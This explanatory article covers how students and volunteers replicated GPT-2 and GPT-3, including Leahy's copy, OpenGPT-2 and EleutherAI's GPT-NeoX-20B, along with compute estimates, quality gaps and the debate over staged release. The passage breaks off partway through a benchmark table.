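# What volunteer and academic replications of large language models show about how fast AI capabilities spread

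## What does it mean to replicate a language model, and what does a time lag measure?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Only a few companies have the resources to build a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at a given date, and since 2019 those companies have often kept their best models to themselves. Students, volunteers and university researchers responded by trying to build copies. These efforts are *grassroots projects*, even when a company or a state donates the computing power. How closely the copies matched the originals, and how long they took to build, is evidence about *diffusion*, the spread of a capability, or of the means to produce it, from the first developer to others. Governments and forecasters care about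 the pace of diffusion because it determines how long the first developer is the only one with a new ability, whether useful or dangerous.

### What goes into a model

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*. Software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually followed, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over billions of tokens. This long first phase on general text is called *pretraining*. Developers often follow it with shorter training on narrower material, called *fine-tuning*, but pretraining made up nearly all of the training for the models of 2019 and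 2020.

Once training ends, anyone who has the weights and a big enough computer can run the model. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, even if its data and training code stay secret. If the developer also releases the data and code, the model is *fully open*.

Training takes compute, data, methods and skilled people. Compute is arithmetic done on specialized chips. Methods include the architecture (the arrangement of the layers of weights), settings such as how much each training step changes the weights, and the software that spreads one model over many chips. Skilled people can keep a training run from failing, and they partly substitute for compute because a better team wastes less of it.

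Two models from the American company OpenAI prompted most of the copying. GPT-2, presented in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights because it feared people would use GPT-2 to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale.

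GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described its architecture, training settings, data mix and test scores. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access only through an API, which takes in text and sends text back. OpenAI (2020) said it chose this because it needed revenue, such a large model was expensive to run, and an API let it cut off people who misused the model.

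An outsider who wanted to replicate GPT-3 had a fairly complete description of it, but still had to collect the data, write the software and find the chips.

### How much computing a model takes

One formula gives a good estimate of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The unit of C is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes four more. For GPT-3:

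6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, since the exact parameter count was slightly under 175 billion. They left out the attention operations, which relate tokens to one another, because these usually add less than 10%.

GPT-3's training compute is easier to picture in chips and days than as a number with 23 zeros. OpenAI trained the model on Nvidia's V100 chips, each of which can do at most 125 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum. *Estimation*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, uses a rate of 30% of the maximum for a V100 run of the same year. At that rate, GPT-3 would have needed about 97,000 chip-days, or a thousand chips for a little over three months.

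The formula is easy to misapply. D counts tokens processed, which can differ a lot from tokens collected. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion, but GPT-3's training covered less than half of the filtered web pages and went through Wikipedia more than three times. Some newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, so N should include only that fraction. C covers one successful run and excludes the failed attempts and small experiments before it. It also doesn't determine the price, since the cost of an operation depends on the chip and the year.

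Still, outsiders can estimate training compute from published facts, and regulators now use it. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a developer. For instance, the European Union's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as one sign of a general-purpose model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. GPT-3 used about three times that amount.

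### How a capability spreads

Rebuilding a model is only one way to obtain its capabilities. Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models in 2022 for the research organization Rethink Priorities. His report, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, distinguishes four routes.

The simplest way for a capability to spread is open publication, where the developer publicly releases the weights, code or data. GPT-2 eventually spread this way, as OpenAI released larger and larger versions during 2019 and finally the full model, announced in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. *Replication* means training a new model from scratch to match a named existing one in design and performance. In incremental research, a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better. Well-funded laboratories tend to prefer this to replication, since building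 the same thing twice earns little credit. Multiple discovery is when two groups reach the same result independently. It matters mostly for judging whether secrecy works, because withholding a result achieves little if somebody else was about to find it anyway.

Another route is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers call it imitation when the stronger model belongs to someone else. Keeping weights behind an API does not close this route, because customers still receive the model's outputs. Leaks and theft are also possible routes, but Cottier set them aside because neither seemed to have played a part in the cases he studied.

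Downloading a model's open weights takes storage, and running them takes chips. Replicating the model takes nearly everything the first developer needed, except that the replicator already knows it can be done.

### What counts as a copy

Cottier's strict test for replication requires the new model to start from random weights, have an identical architecture, and perform within 2% of the original on the same *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions. Nobody expects the weights to match, because two independent training runs never end with the same values.

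Under this definition, a rival's model with a different design is not a replication, even if it beats the original and the capability has spread widely. A model that follows the published design but was trained with too little compute doesn't count either, because its scores are too low. Cottier calls the 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because the developers of OPT-175B, a 2022 model from Facebook's parent company Meta, had described their model as comparable to GPT-3. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just meets a threshold that was based partly on it. With a 1% threshold, Cottier would have found no successful replication of GPT-3.

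Any such test depends on how one measures the *quality gap*, the difference in measured performance between the original and its copy. One common measure is *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms, flip the sign and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

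where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If a model gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity would be 20, as though it were picking blindly among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of text that researchers use for this purpose, GPT-2 scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5.

The quantity before that last step of undoing the logarithm is the *cross-entropy loss*, which Kaplan and colleagues found to fall very regularly as models grow. In their fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. A team with a tenth of the compute should then have a loss about 12% higher. The increase in loss from using less compute is therefore fairly predictable, but it is much harder to work out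 what the model can no longer do as a result.

Perplexity scores per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. The test text must also be absent from the training data. Brown and colleagues dropped several standard perplexity tests because GPT-3's training data included the Wikipedia articles they used.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is easier to interpret, but it can depend heavily on the prompt. LAMBADA, for example, tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when the answer depends on the whole paragraph. GPT-2 got 63% right. GPT-3 got 76% when the prompt contained only the passage, and 86% when it also contained several worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format. Changing the prompt alone made a difference of ten points, five times the margin in Cottier's test. On HellaSwag, where the task is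 to pick the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, the worked examples made a difference of less than half a point. Comparing the accuracy of an original and a copy therefore means little unless both were tested with the same prompts.

Well-known benchmarks may also make the copies look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones.

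### Four different lags

A *lag* is the time from when a capability first appears to when a specified group gets it by a specified route. People often leave out the group and the route, so the word can mean at least four different things.

One kind of time lag is the time until a rival company matches the model. Cottier counts seven months for GPT-3, ending when the London laboratory DeepMind produced a better model named Gopher. But DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year, so someone relying on public announcements would have counted 19 months. The starting date is also uncertain. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had its GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier. When companies are secretive, publication dates may be a poor guide to when each company gained the capability.

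Another lag is the time until anyone can download a model that matches the original. It ends only when a developer that can build such a model decides to give it away. OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3, and even then Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose requests it approved.

The time until individuals can run an equally capable model on hardware they can own should be measured separately, because being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size takes up 350 gigabytes of memory, while the leading AI chip of 2022 held 80. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. People will be able to run equally capable models at home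 when somebody fits the same ability into a much smaller model or when memory becomes much cheaper.

Volunteer and academic replications are the most direct evidence of how long it takes before a small group can train an equally capable model from scratch. This lag depends on the price of compute and on how widely the know-how has spread, and it can be far longer than the other three lags. Cottier was 85% confident that no academic or independent group had done this on its own within two years of GPT-3.

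A short wait for a downloadable model of equal ability does not show that small groups are catching up if the model came from a company with a large cluster of chips and a reason to give its work away. The people who download it gain the ability but not the means to build the next model.

Even a properly labeled lag needs a rule for calculating it. One clear rule, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), is to count the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which no open model had yet matched. The 3.4 months is therefore the age of the level GLM-5.2 had reached, not the time its developers needed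 to reach the frontier.

A time lag and a quality gap describe the same distance in different units. Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or by 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability. The lag also depends on which capability is measured. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

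## What did students and volunteers achieve when they copied GPT-2?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, and released the full model 264 days later, on November 5. In between, an undergraduate in Munich and two master's students at Brown University each trained a model of the same size, 1.5 billion parameters. The Brown model came close to the original's performance, while the Munich model was far worse, even though its maker had at least as much hardware as OpenAI.

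### What OpenAI wanted from the delay

OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 to itself for long. When it announced the model, it acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish it. OpenAI hoped that delaying the release would limit how many organizations did so at first and give AI researchers time to discuss the implications of such models. It also promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the company was thinking about more than GPT-2. Its researchers had begun to study how performance improves with scale, he writes, so they could already imagine the much stronger models that would follow.

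In May, OpenAI turned the delay into a plan it called staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions and study how people were using each one after its release. Selected research partners got the largest versions early. The possibility of copying influenced these decisions from the start. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train an equally capable model.

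| Date in 2019 | Days since the announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 0 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases a version with 124 million parameters |
| May | about 80 | OpenAI releases a version with 355 million |
| June 6 | 112 | Connor Leahy announces a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and plans to release it on July 1 |
| June 13 | 119 | Leahy decides not to release it |
| August 20 | 187 | OpenAI releases a version with 774 million and reports that more than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
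| August 22 | 189 | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen release OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion |
| November 5 | 264 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older sources use those numbers.

### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), when he began the project he had never used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, or a TPU, Google's specialized AI chip. He worked about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and spent 600 to 800 euros on preparing the data, testing the code and running experiments.

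Leahy paid nothing for computing power, the expensive part of the project, because a Google program called the TensorFlow Research Cloud lent TPUs to researchers. Whenever he ran short, he told the staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. He ended up with a cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's, and trained his model on it for around a week.

OpenAI's technical paper (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described the model and the idea behind its dataset, but OpenAI had not released the training code, so Leahy had to guess at several settings. He didn't know how OpenAI had changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, during training. He was also unsure how it had used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model doesn't depend too much on any of them. Adam,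 the standard method for calculating the adjustments, needed more memory than his chips had, so he used Adafactor, which needs less.

He also used different data, gathering his own web pages from newer Reddit links and extracting their text with only one tool where OpenAI had used two. He guessed that OpenAI had joined documents end to end with a marker between them. He added a rule of his own that, 70% of the time, gave the model only texts at least 512 tokens long.

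On June 6, Leahy wrote that he would release the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. A week later he published new perplexity scores, which he had calculated with OpenAI's help. Lower scores are better. The last column shows the record on each test before GPT-2, as reported in OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Record before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
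| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| PTB (Penn Tree Bank) | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

Leahy's figures for GPT-2 are slightly higher than OpenAI's on two of the three tests, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap between GPT-2 and Leahy's copy. On LAMBADA, GPT-2's uncertainty was about equal to that of a random choice among nine words, compared with 109 for the copy. The copy also fell short of the older records on all three tests, though some of those records were set by models trained specifically for the test.

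In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) explains why he had overestimated his copy. His evaluation code had errors, and he had used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand. He had also let training text mix with test text, which makes a model look better than it is because it is tested on text it was trained on. The writing samples he had published came from a version about halfway through training. He had assumed that his results would match OpenAI's because his hardware did and his code followed the published description as closely as he could manage. He now thought his model was no more dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

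Leahy also decided not to release his model. He explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which a LessWrong discussion of the same name quotes at length. After an hour-long conversation with Clark and two of GPT-2's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, he still planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy came to believe that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2.

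One commenter called Leahy's decision to withhold his copy purely symbolic, since the copy was weaker than a model that was already public. Leahy did see one practical risk in releasing it, which was that someone could use it to build a better model with less compute. But he lost little by withholding it, so the episode is weak evidence that an appeal to safety would stop someone whose copy worked well.

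### Five groups that published nothing

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on August 20, six months after the first release, it said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model.

Some developers had deliberately held back models. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, decided against releasing a large version. So did the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built a similar model called Grover to generate fake news and learn how to detect it. The startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. Nvidia, meanwhile, had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

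OpenAI's count of "more than five" groups is hard to interpret because it didn't name them or publish their scores, explaining that such conversations involve proprietary systems. Some of the groups' models may have matched GPT-2 only in size, as Leahy's did, even though he had announced his replication in good faith. OpenAI also had a reason to cite the number, because it supported the argument that developers could coordinate on what to release. Even so, the report suggests that the ability to build GPT-2 spread faster than the model itself. Several groups could apparently train something like it within six months, and all of them chose not to publish.

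### OpenGPT-2

Two days after that report, Gokaslan and Cohen put their copy online for anyone to download. They had recently finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown. Gokaslan disagreed with OpenAI's view that the model was too dangerous to share, and Brook (2025) writes in *AI's Robin Hood* that the two built their copy to prove a point.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy and copying it took specialized knowledge. They wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had reproduced many of GPT-2's results, so a great many other people could too.

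Most of their description concerns the data. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It kept only pages whose links had earned at least three points from other users, as a cheap sign that a human had found them worth reading. Gokaslan and Cohen built a substitute called OpenWebText:

1. They took links with more than three upvotes from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts.
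2. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also removed Wikipedia, because several benchmarks use its articles.
3. They extracted the text from each page with a program called Newspaper, and used another, fastText, to keep only English.
4. They removed near-duplicates. For this they broke each document into short overlapping sequences, called 5-grams, and discarded documents whose similarity to another was above 0.5. Comparing every possible pair would have taken far too long, so they used locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar documents similar codes and so narrows the search to likely matches.
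5. They removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

The students had to guess at much of the filtering, because OpenAI had published few details about how it cleaned its data. After releasing OpenWebText, they examined 260,000 documents from the real WebText and found that these ran from 40 to 1,024 tokens. Their own dataset had a higher minimum length and no maximum.

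They also tried several times, without success, to ask OpenAI about the model and how the company had tested it. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the researcher they had written to "gets a lot of email," and that OpenAI had publicized a separate address for questions about GPT-2.

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the Grover team's training code. That team had trained on a similarly large body of text, so the students could reuse many of the settings with little change.

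The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They had split text into tokens with the tool OpenAI released alongside its small models, which removes one common obstacle to comparing such scores. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the figures suggested OpenGPT-2 was slightly less powerful than the full GPT-2. "Similar" is too vague to show whether OpenGPT-2 would meet Cottier's test of scoring within 2% of the original. The students also reported no scores for question answering, translation or summarization, the tasks OpenAI had used to show that GPT-2 could do more than continue a text.

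Both teams published a sample that began with the same prompt, a claim that recycling is bad for the world. GPT-2's sample was against recycling throughout and at one point blamed it for obesity. OpenGPT-2's sample began against recycling, drifted into the harm that plastic does to the oceans, and ended with a call to join a recycling network. One sample from each model is weak evidence, especially as OpenAI had picked its samples by hand. 乾明 (2019) compared the two texts in *有人做出了中文版GPT-2*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and noted that Reddit users disagreed about how good the copy was.

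The students estimated that training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided free through the program that had also supplied Leahy. The estimate covers one training run with finished code and excludes the students' time and any earlier experiments. The students added that slower training on other hardware would cost much less.

The training run itself doesn't seem to have been any cheaper for those who copied GPT-2 than for OpenAI. In a January 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that the original run took 168 hours on 32 TPUs at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. He also reported spending about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

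The OpenWebText dataset stayed in use longer than the model. In 2023, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Developers who wanted training data like GPT-2's could skip most of the work that Gokaslan and Cohen had done.

### Why equal compute did not give equal models

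Leahy had GPT-2's published design, a dataset built on the same principle and enough chips, but his model still performed much worse than GPT-2. The gap was smallest on WikiText2, where his model's cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was 29% higher. Under the scaling rule from Kaplan and colleagues, which links loss to compute, a well-run project could have matched Leahy's result with less than 1% of GPT-2's training compute. This figure is only illustrative, because the rule was fitted to different text.

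In 2020 another solo developer, also using Google's free chips, trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI had. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2* (2020) reports a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, against 17 for OpenAI's model, which means a loss about 7% higher. The model sizes and test texts differ from Leahy's, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but cutting the training short seems to have hurt performance much less than whatever went wrong in Leahy's Munich replication.

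It is uncertain what went wrong with Leahy's copy. He blamed his training setup and settings, and thought he had found faults that would be easy to fix, but he chose not to continue. Nobody changed the settings one at a time to see which mattered.

The Brown students probably did better because they started from code that already worked. Grover's developers had found settings suited to a large model, and the students reused them. The students claimed that copying GPT-2 took no special expertise, but they needed little of their own partly because so much was already in the code. They also had two Brown professors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex, as coauthors. Grover appeared in May 2019 and OpenGPT-2 in August, so forecasters may be better able to predict when copies will appear from the release of good training code than from the publication of the original paper.

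Both 2019 copies also depended on computing donated by Google. Gokaslan told WIRED that a high school student could probably make such a copy with some guidance, but that student would also have needed about $50,000 worth of computing. In Leahy's experience, Google asked for few credentials, which made the project possible for people who could never have paid for it. If Google had been less generous, OpenAI might have had no public copy to respond to in 2019, even though several better-funded groups could have made one.

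### Did the copies make withholding pointless?

Cohen thought withholding GPT-2 did more harm than good. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models. The Grover team's research supported his claim about detection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

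Gokaslan and Cohen also argued that their copy added little risk. OpenAI had reported in August that the 774-million-parameter version was roughly as good at producing fake news as the full model, and anyone could already download that version. Later results support their argument. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2, and OpenAI published the averages in November: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI had therefore released most of the ability that worried it before OpenGPT-2 came out.

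OpenAI replied that copying was no reason to stop being careful. Brundage accepted that Gokaslan and Cohen had shown how wider access to computers and skills was enabling more people to do this work. He still wanted anyone attempting it to proceed with caution and discuss their release plans with OpenAI. In OpenAI's defense, Clark told MIT Technology Review that if AI researchers succeeded in building far more powerful systems, they would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and GPT-2 could be one of them.

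I think these arguments are mostly about different things.

Huyen and Cohen were judging whether the delay kept GPT-2 from anyone, while Clark was defending it as practice for later models. The delay did keep a full-size model from the public for 189 days, but only because the groups that could have published one chose not to. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats this dependence on other developers as central to staged release. AI researchers normally share their software, so a company that withholds a model needs everyone else who can build it to withhold it too.

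OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. Cornell ran its surveys, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without its help. OpenGPT-2 probably didn't change the release date by much, because OpenAI had already said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months.

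Clark has since conceded part of the critics' case. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing the decision to a financial bet, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Leahy went back to copying OpenAI's models in July 2020, when he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group whose first goal, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, was to replicate GPT-3.

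## How close did the volunteers of EleutherAI come to GPT-3?

EleutherAI's founders wanted to build a copy of GPT-3 that anyone could download, but the group never trained one at full size. Its largest model in this project, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022. It had 11% of GPT-3's parameters and took about 18% as much compute to train. On 16 language tests it averaged 48%, while GPT-3 averaged 52%.

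### From a chat server to a 20-billion-parameter model

The group formed on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Leahy still had free access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, and a few people wanted to see what they could do with those chips. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) says the group didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, as Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recount in *EleutherAI*. Anyone could join the server, read the discussions and pick up a task. Nobody was paid, and some volunteers lost interest or delivered their work late.

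| Model | Released | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's parameters | Donated chips | Months since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 21, 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 0.7% and 1.5% | Google TPUs | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3% | Google TPUs | 12 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 9, 2022 | 20 billion | 11% | CoreWeave GPUs | 20 |

The last column measures time from the publication of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. None of the models matched GPT-3, so these figures don't show how long it took to match it.

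The ten months for GPT-Neo also overstate how long the work took. The volunteers thought of the two small models as practice for something far larger, and left the finished weights on their hard drives for months. They were surprised when people wanted the models. By July 2021, users had downloaded the group's models more than 100,000 times.

GPT-J was a side project too. Ben Wang wrote new training software for medium-sized models, and the group used it on spare TPUs while waiting for hardware for its main project. According to Phang and colleagues, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were each the largest public English models of their type when they came out, apart from an 11-billion-parameter model that performed worse than much smaller ones.

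That main project depended on CoreWeave, a young cloud-computing company. On January 2, 2021, Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, announced that CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs, the type of chip OpenAI had used, to train a model of GPT-3's size. Neither side would pay the other. In return for the GPUs, EleutherAI would publicly thank the company, publish the weights, and try to distill the model into one that was cheaper to run.

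### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training data but not released it, so the volunteers had to collect their own. They looked first at Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but were appalled by the quality of the average page, so they decided to combine it with many smaller collections that they expected to be better. The resulting dataset, which they called the Pile, took months and many contributors to build. One contributor, a web developer who had found the group through Reddit, spent his first month there collecting and processing data. The group published its paper on the Pile on New Year's Day 2021.

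The Pile holds 825 GiB of text (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) from 22 sources. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), who describe the dataset and the model in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, sort the sources into five groups:

- academic and professional writing, such as medical papers, physics and mathematics preprints, court opinions and patents
- web text, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and OpenWebText2, a newer collection made on the same principle as the Brown students' dataset
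- books
- dialogue, such as film subtitles, chat logs and proceedings of the European Parliament
- everything else, including computer code from GitHub, mathematics problems, and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron

The Pile differs from GPT-3's training data, which consisted of web pages, books and Wikipedia. In the first version of the paper, Black and colleagues counted the tokens in the part of the Pile they had set aside for testing. Medical papers from PubMed Central made up 15% of those tokens and Common Crawl 14%. Code from GitHub, one collection of books, and preprints in physics, mathematics and related fields made up about 11% each.

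Like OpenAI, the volunteers repeated the sources they considered best, so that the model would train on them more often. They did not remove duplicates from the finished dataset, although most developers of larger models did. Several research groups had found that removing duplicates improves a model. Black and colleagues saw no sign that duplicates had harmed their own model, but had too little compute to test this properly.

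The Pile also helped people outside the group. According to CoreWeave, no public dataset of its size and quality had existed before the Pile for training large language models. The startup AI21 Labs used it to train Jurassic-1, a model of about GPT-3's size. A company with enough chips could therefore skip months of work that the volunteers had done without pay.

### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave eventually provided 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips, in twelve servers of eight. The model was too big for a single chip, so the software divided its layers into four groups and split each group between two chips. Each server therefore held one complete copy. The servers processed different text at the same time, then combined the adjustments they had calculated. This arrangement kept most of the communication between chips inside each server, where it is fastest.

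Developers would ideally try many settings before a long run and keep the best. This was too expensive for a model with 20 billion parameters, so Black and colleagues relied on the GPT-3 paper. They used the same batch size as the full GPT-3, about 3.15 million tokens for each adjustment of the weights. OpenAI had not trained a 20-billion-parameter model, so the team set the learning rate between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They chose the weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, based on their own small experiments.

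Anyone repeating this run would need to notice that the paper gives two different learning rates. Its main text gives 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, as does EleutherAI's page for downloading the model, but its full list of settings gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times as much. The larger number must be the right one, because the group lowered the rate to a tenth of its starting value over the run, and the list gives 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ as the minimum.

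GPT-NeoX's architecture also differed from GPT-3's. Each layer of GPT-3 runs an attention step and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. GPT-NeoX runs both steps at once and adds the results. This had made training about 15% faster in GPT-J's software. The volunteers also changed how the model represents word order. They left out the "sparse" attention layers that OpenAI had used to save computation, because these would have complicated the code.

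One change was a mistake. Before each step, the model rescales its numbers to a standard range, an operation called layer normalization (LN). The attention and feed-forward steps were supposed to share one such operation:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

The code gave each step its own:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

By the time anyone noticed the mistake, the run was too far along to start again. In later experiments with small models, the mistake made no difference to performance. The volunteers were lucky, since they could not have afforded to repeat the run.

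GPT-NeoX could not have met Cottier's strict definition of a replication, however well it scored, because its architecture was not identical to GPT-3's. But most of the differences were attempts to improve the design or simplify the work, and they probably matter far less than GPT-NeoX's smaller number of parameters.

### How much compute the run used

The group trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, which makes 472 billion tokens. This was more than the 300 billion that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and it meant going through parts of the Pile again. The formula from earlier, C = 6ND, gives:

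6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²² FLOP

That is 18% of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. The exact parameter count, 20.55 billion, would raise the total only to 5.8 × 10²².

Cottier's estimate is much higher, at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. He calls this "roughly 3x that of GPT-3", but he must mean roughly a third. He probably worked from the hardware instead of the formula. Multiplying 96 chips by 90 days, by an A100's maximum speed of 312 trillion operations per second, and by an efficiency of 40% gives his figure. Epoch AI puts typical efficiency for large runs at 30–50%, so 40% would have been a reasonable guess.

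Black and colleagues report more precisely that the run took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, and that each chip averaged 117 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second), which is 37.5% of the maximum. Using these numbers gives a total of 7.4 × 10²² FLOP and explains about half of the discrepancy.

The other half probably comes from a trick for saving memory. To work out how to adjust the weights, the computer needs the intermediate results from every layer. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so the group set its software to discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. This repeats the two operations per parameter that it takes to make a prediction, and raises the total from six operations to eight:

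8 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 7.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is within 3% of the total from the hardware. The better figure to compare with GPT-3 is 5.7 × 10²², since OpenAI's total also leaves out any repeated calculations. Even so, two sensible methods gave results that differed by more than 60% for a model whose developers had published nearly everything about it.

### How far the copies fell short

OpenAI sold access to four sizes of GPT-3, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and DaVinci. It had not officially confirmed their sizes, but Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, worked out that Curie probably had 6.7 billion parameters and DaVinci the full 175 billion. EleutherAI had also written a program that runs the same tests on different models. Black and colleagues used it on their own models and, through the API, on OpenAI's, which avoided comparing scores from different prompts.

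The scores below are percentages of correct answers without any worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J (6B) | Curie (about 6.7B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | DaVinci (about 175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
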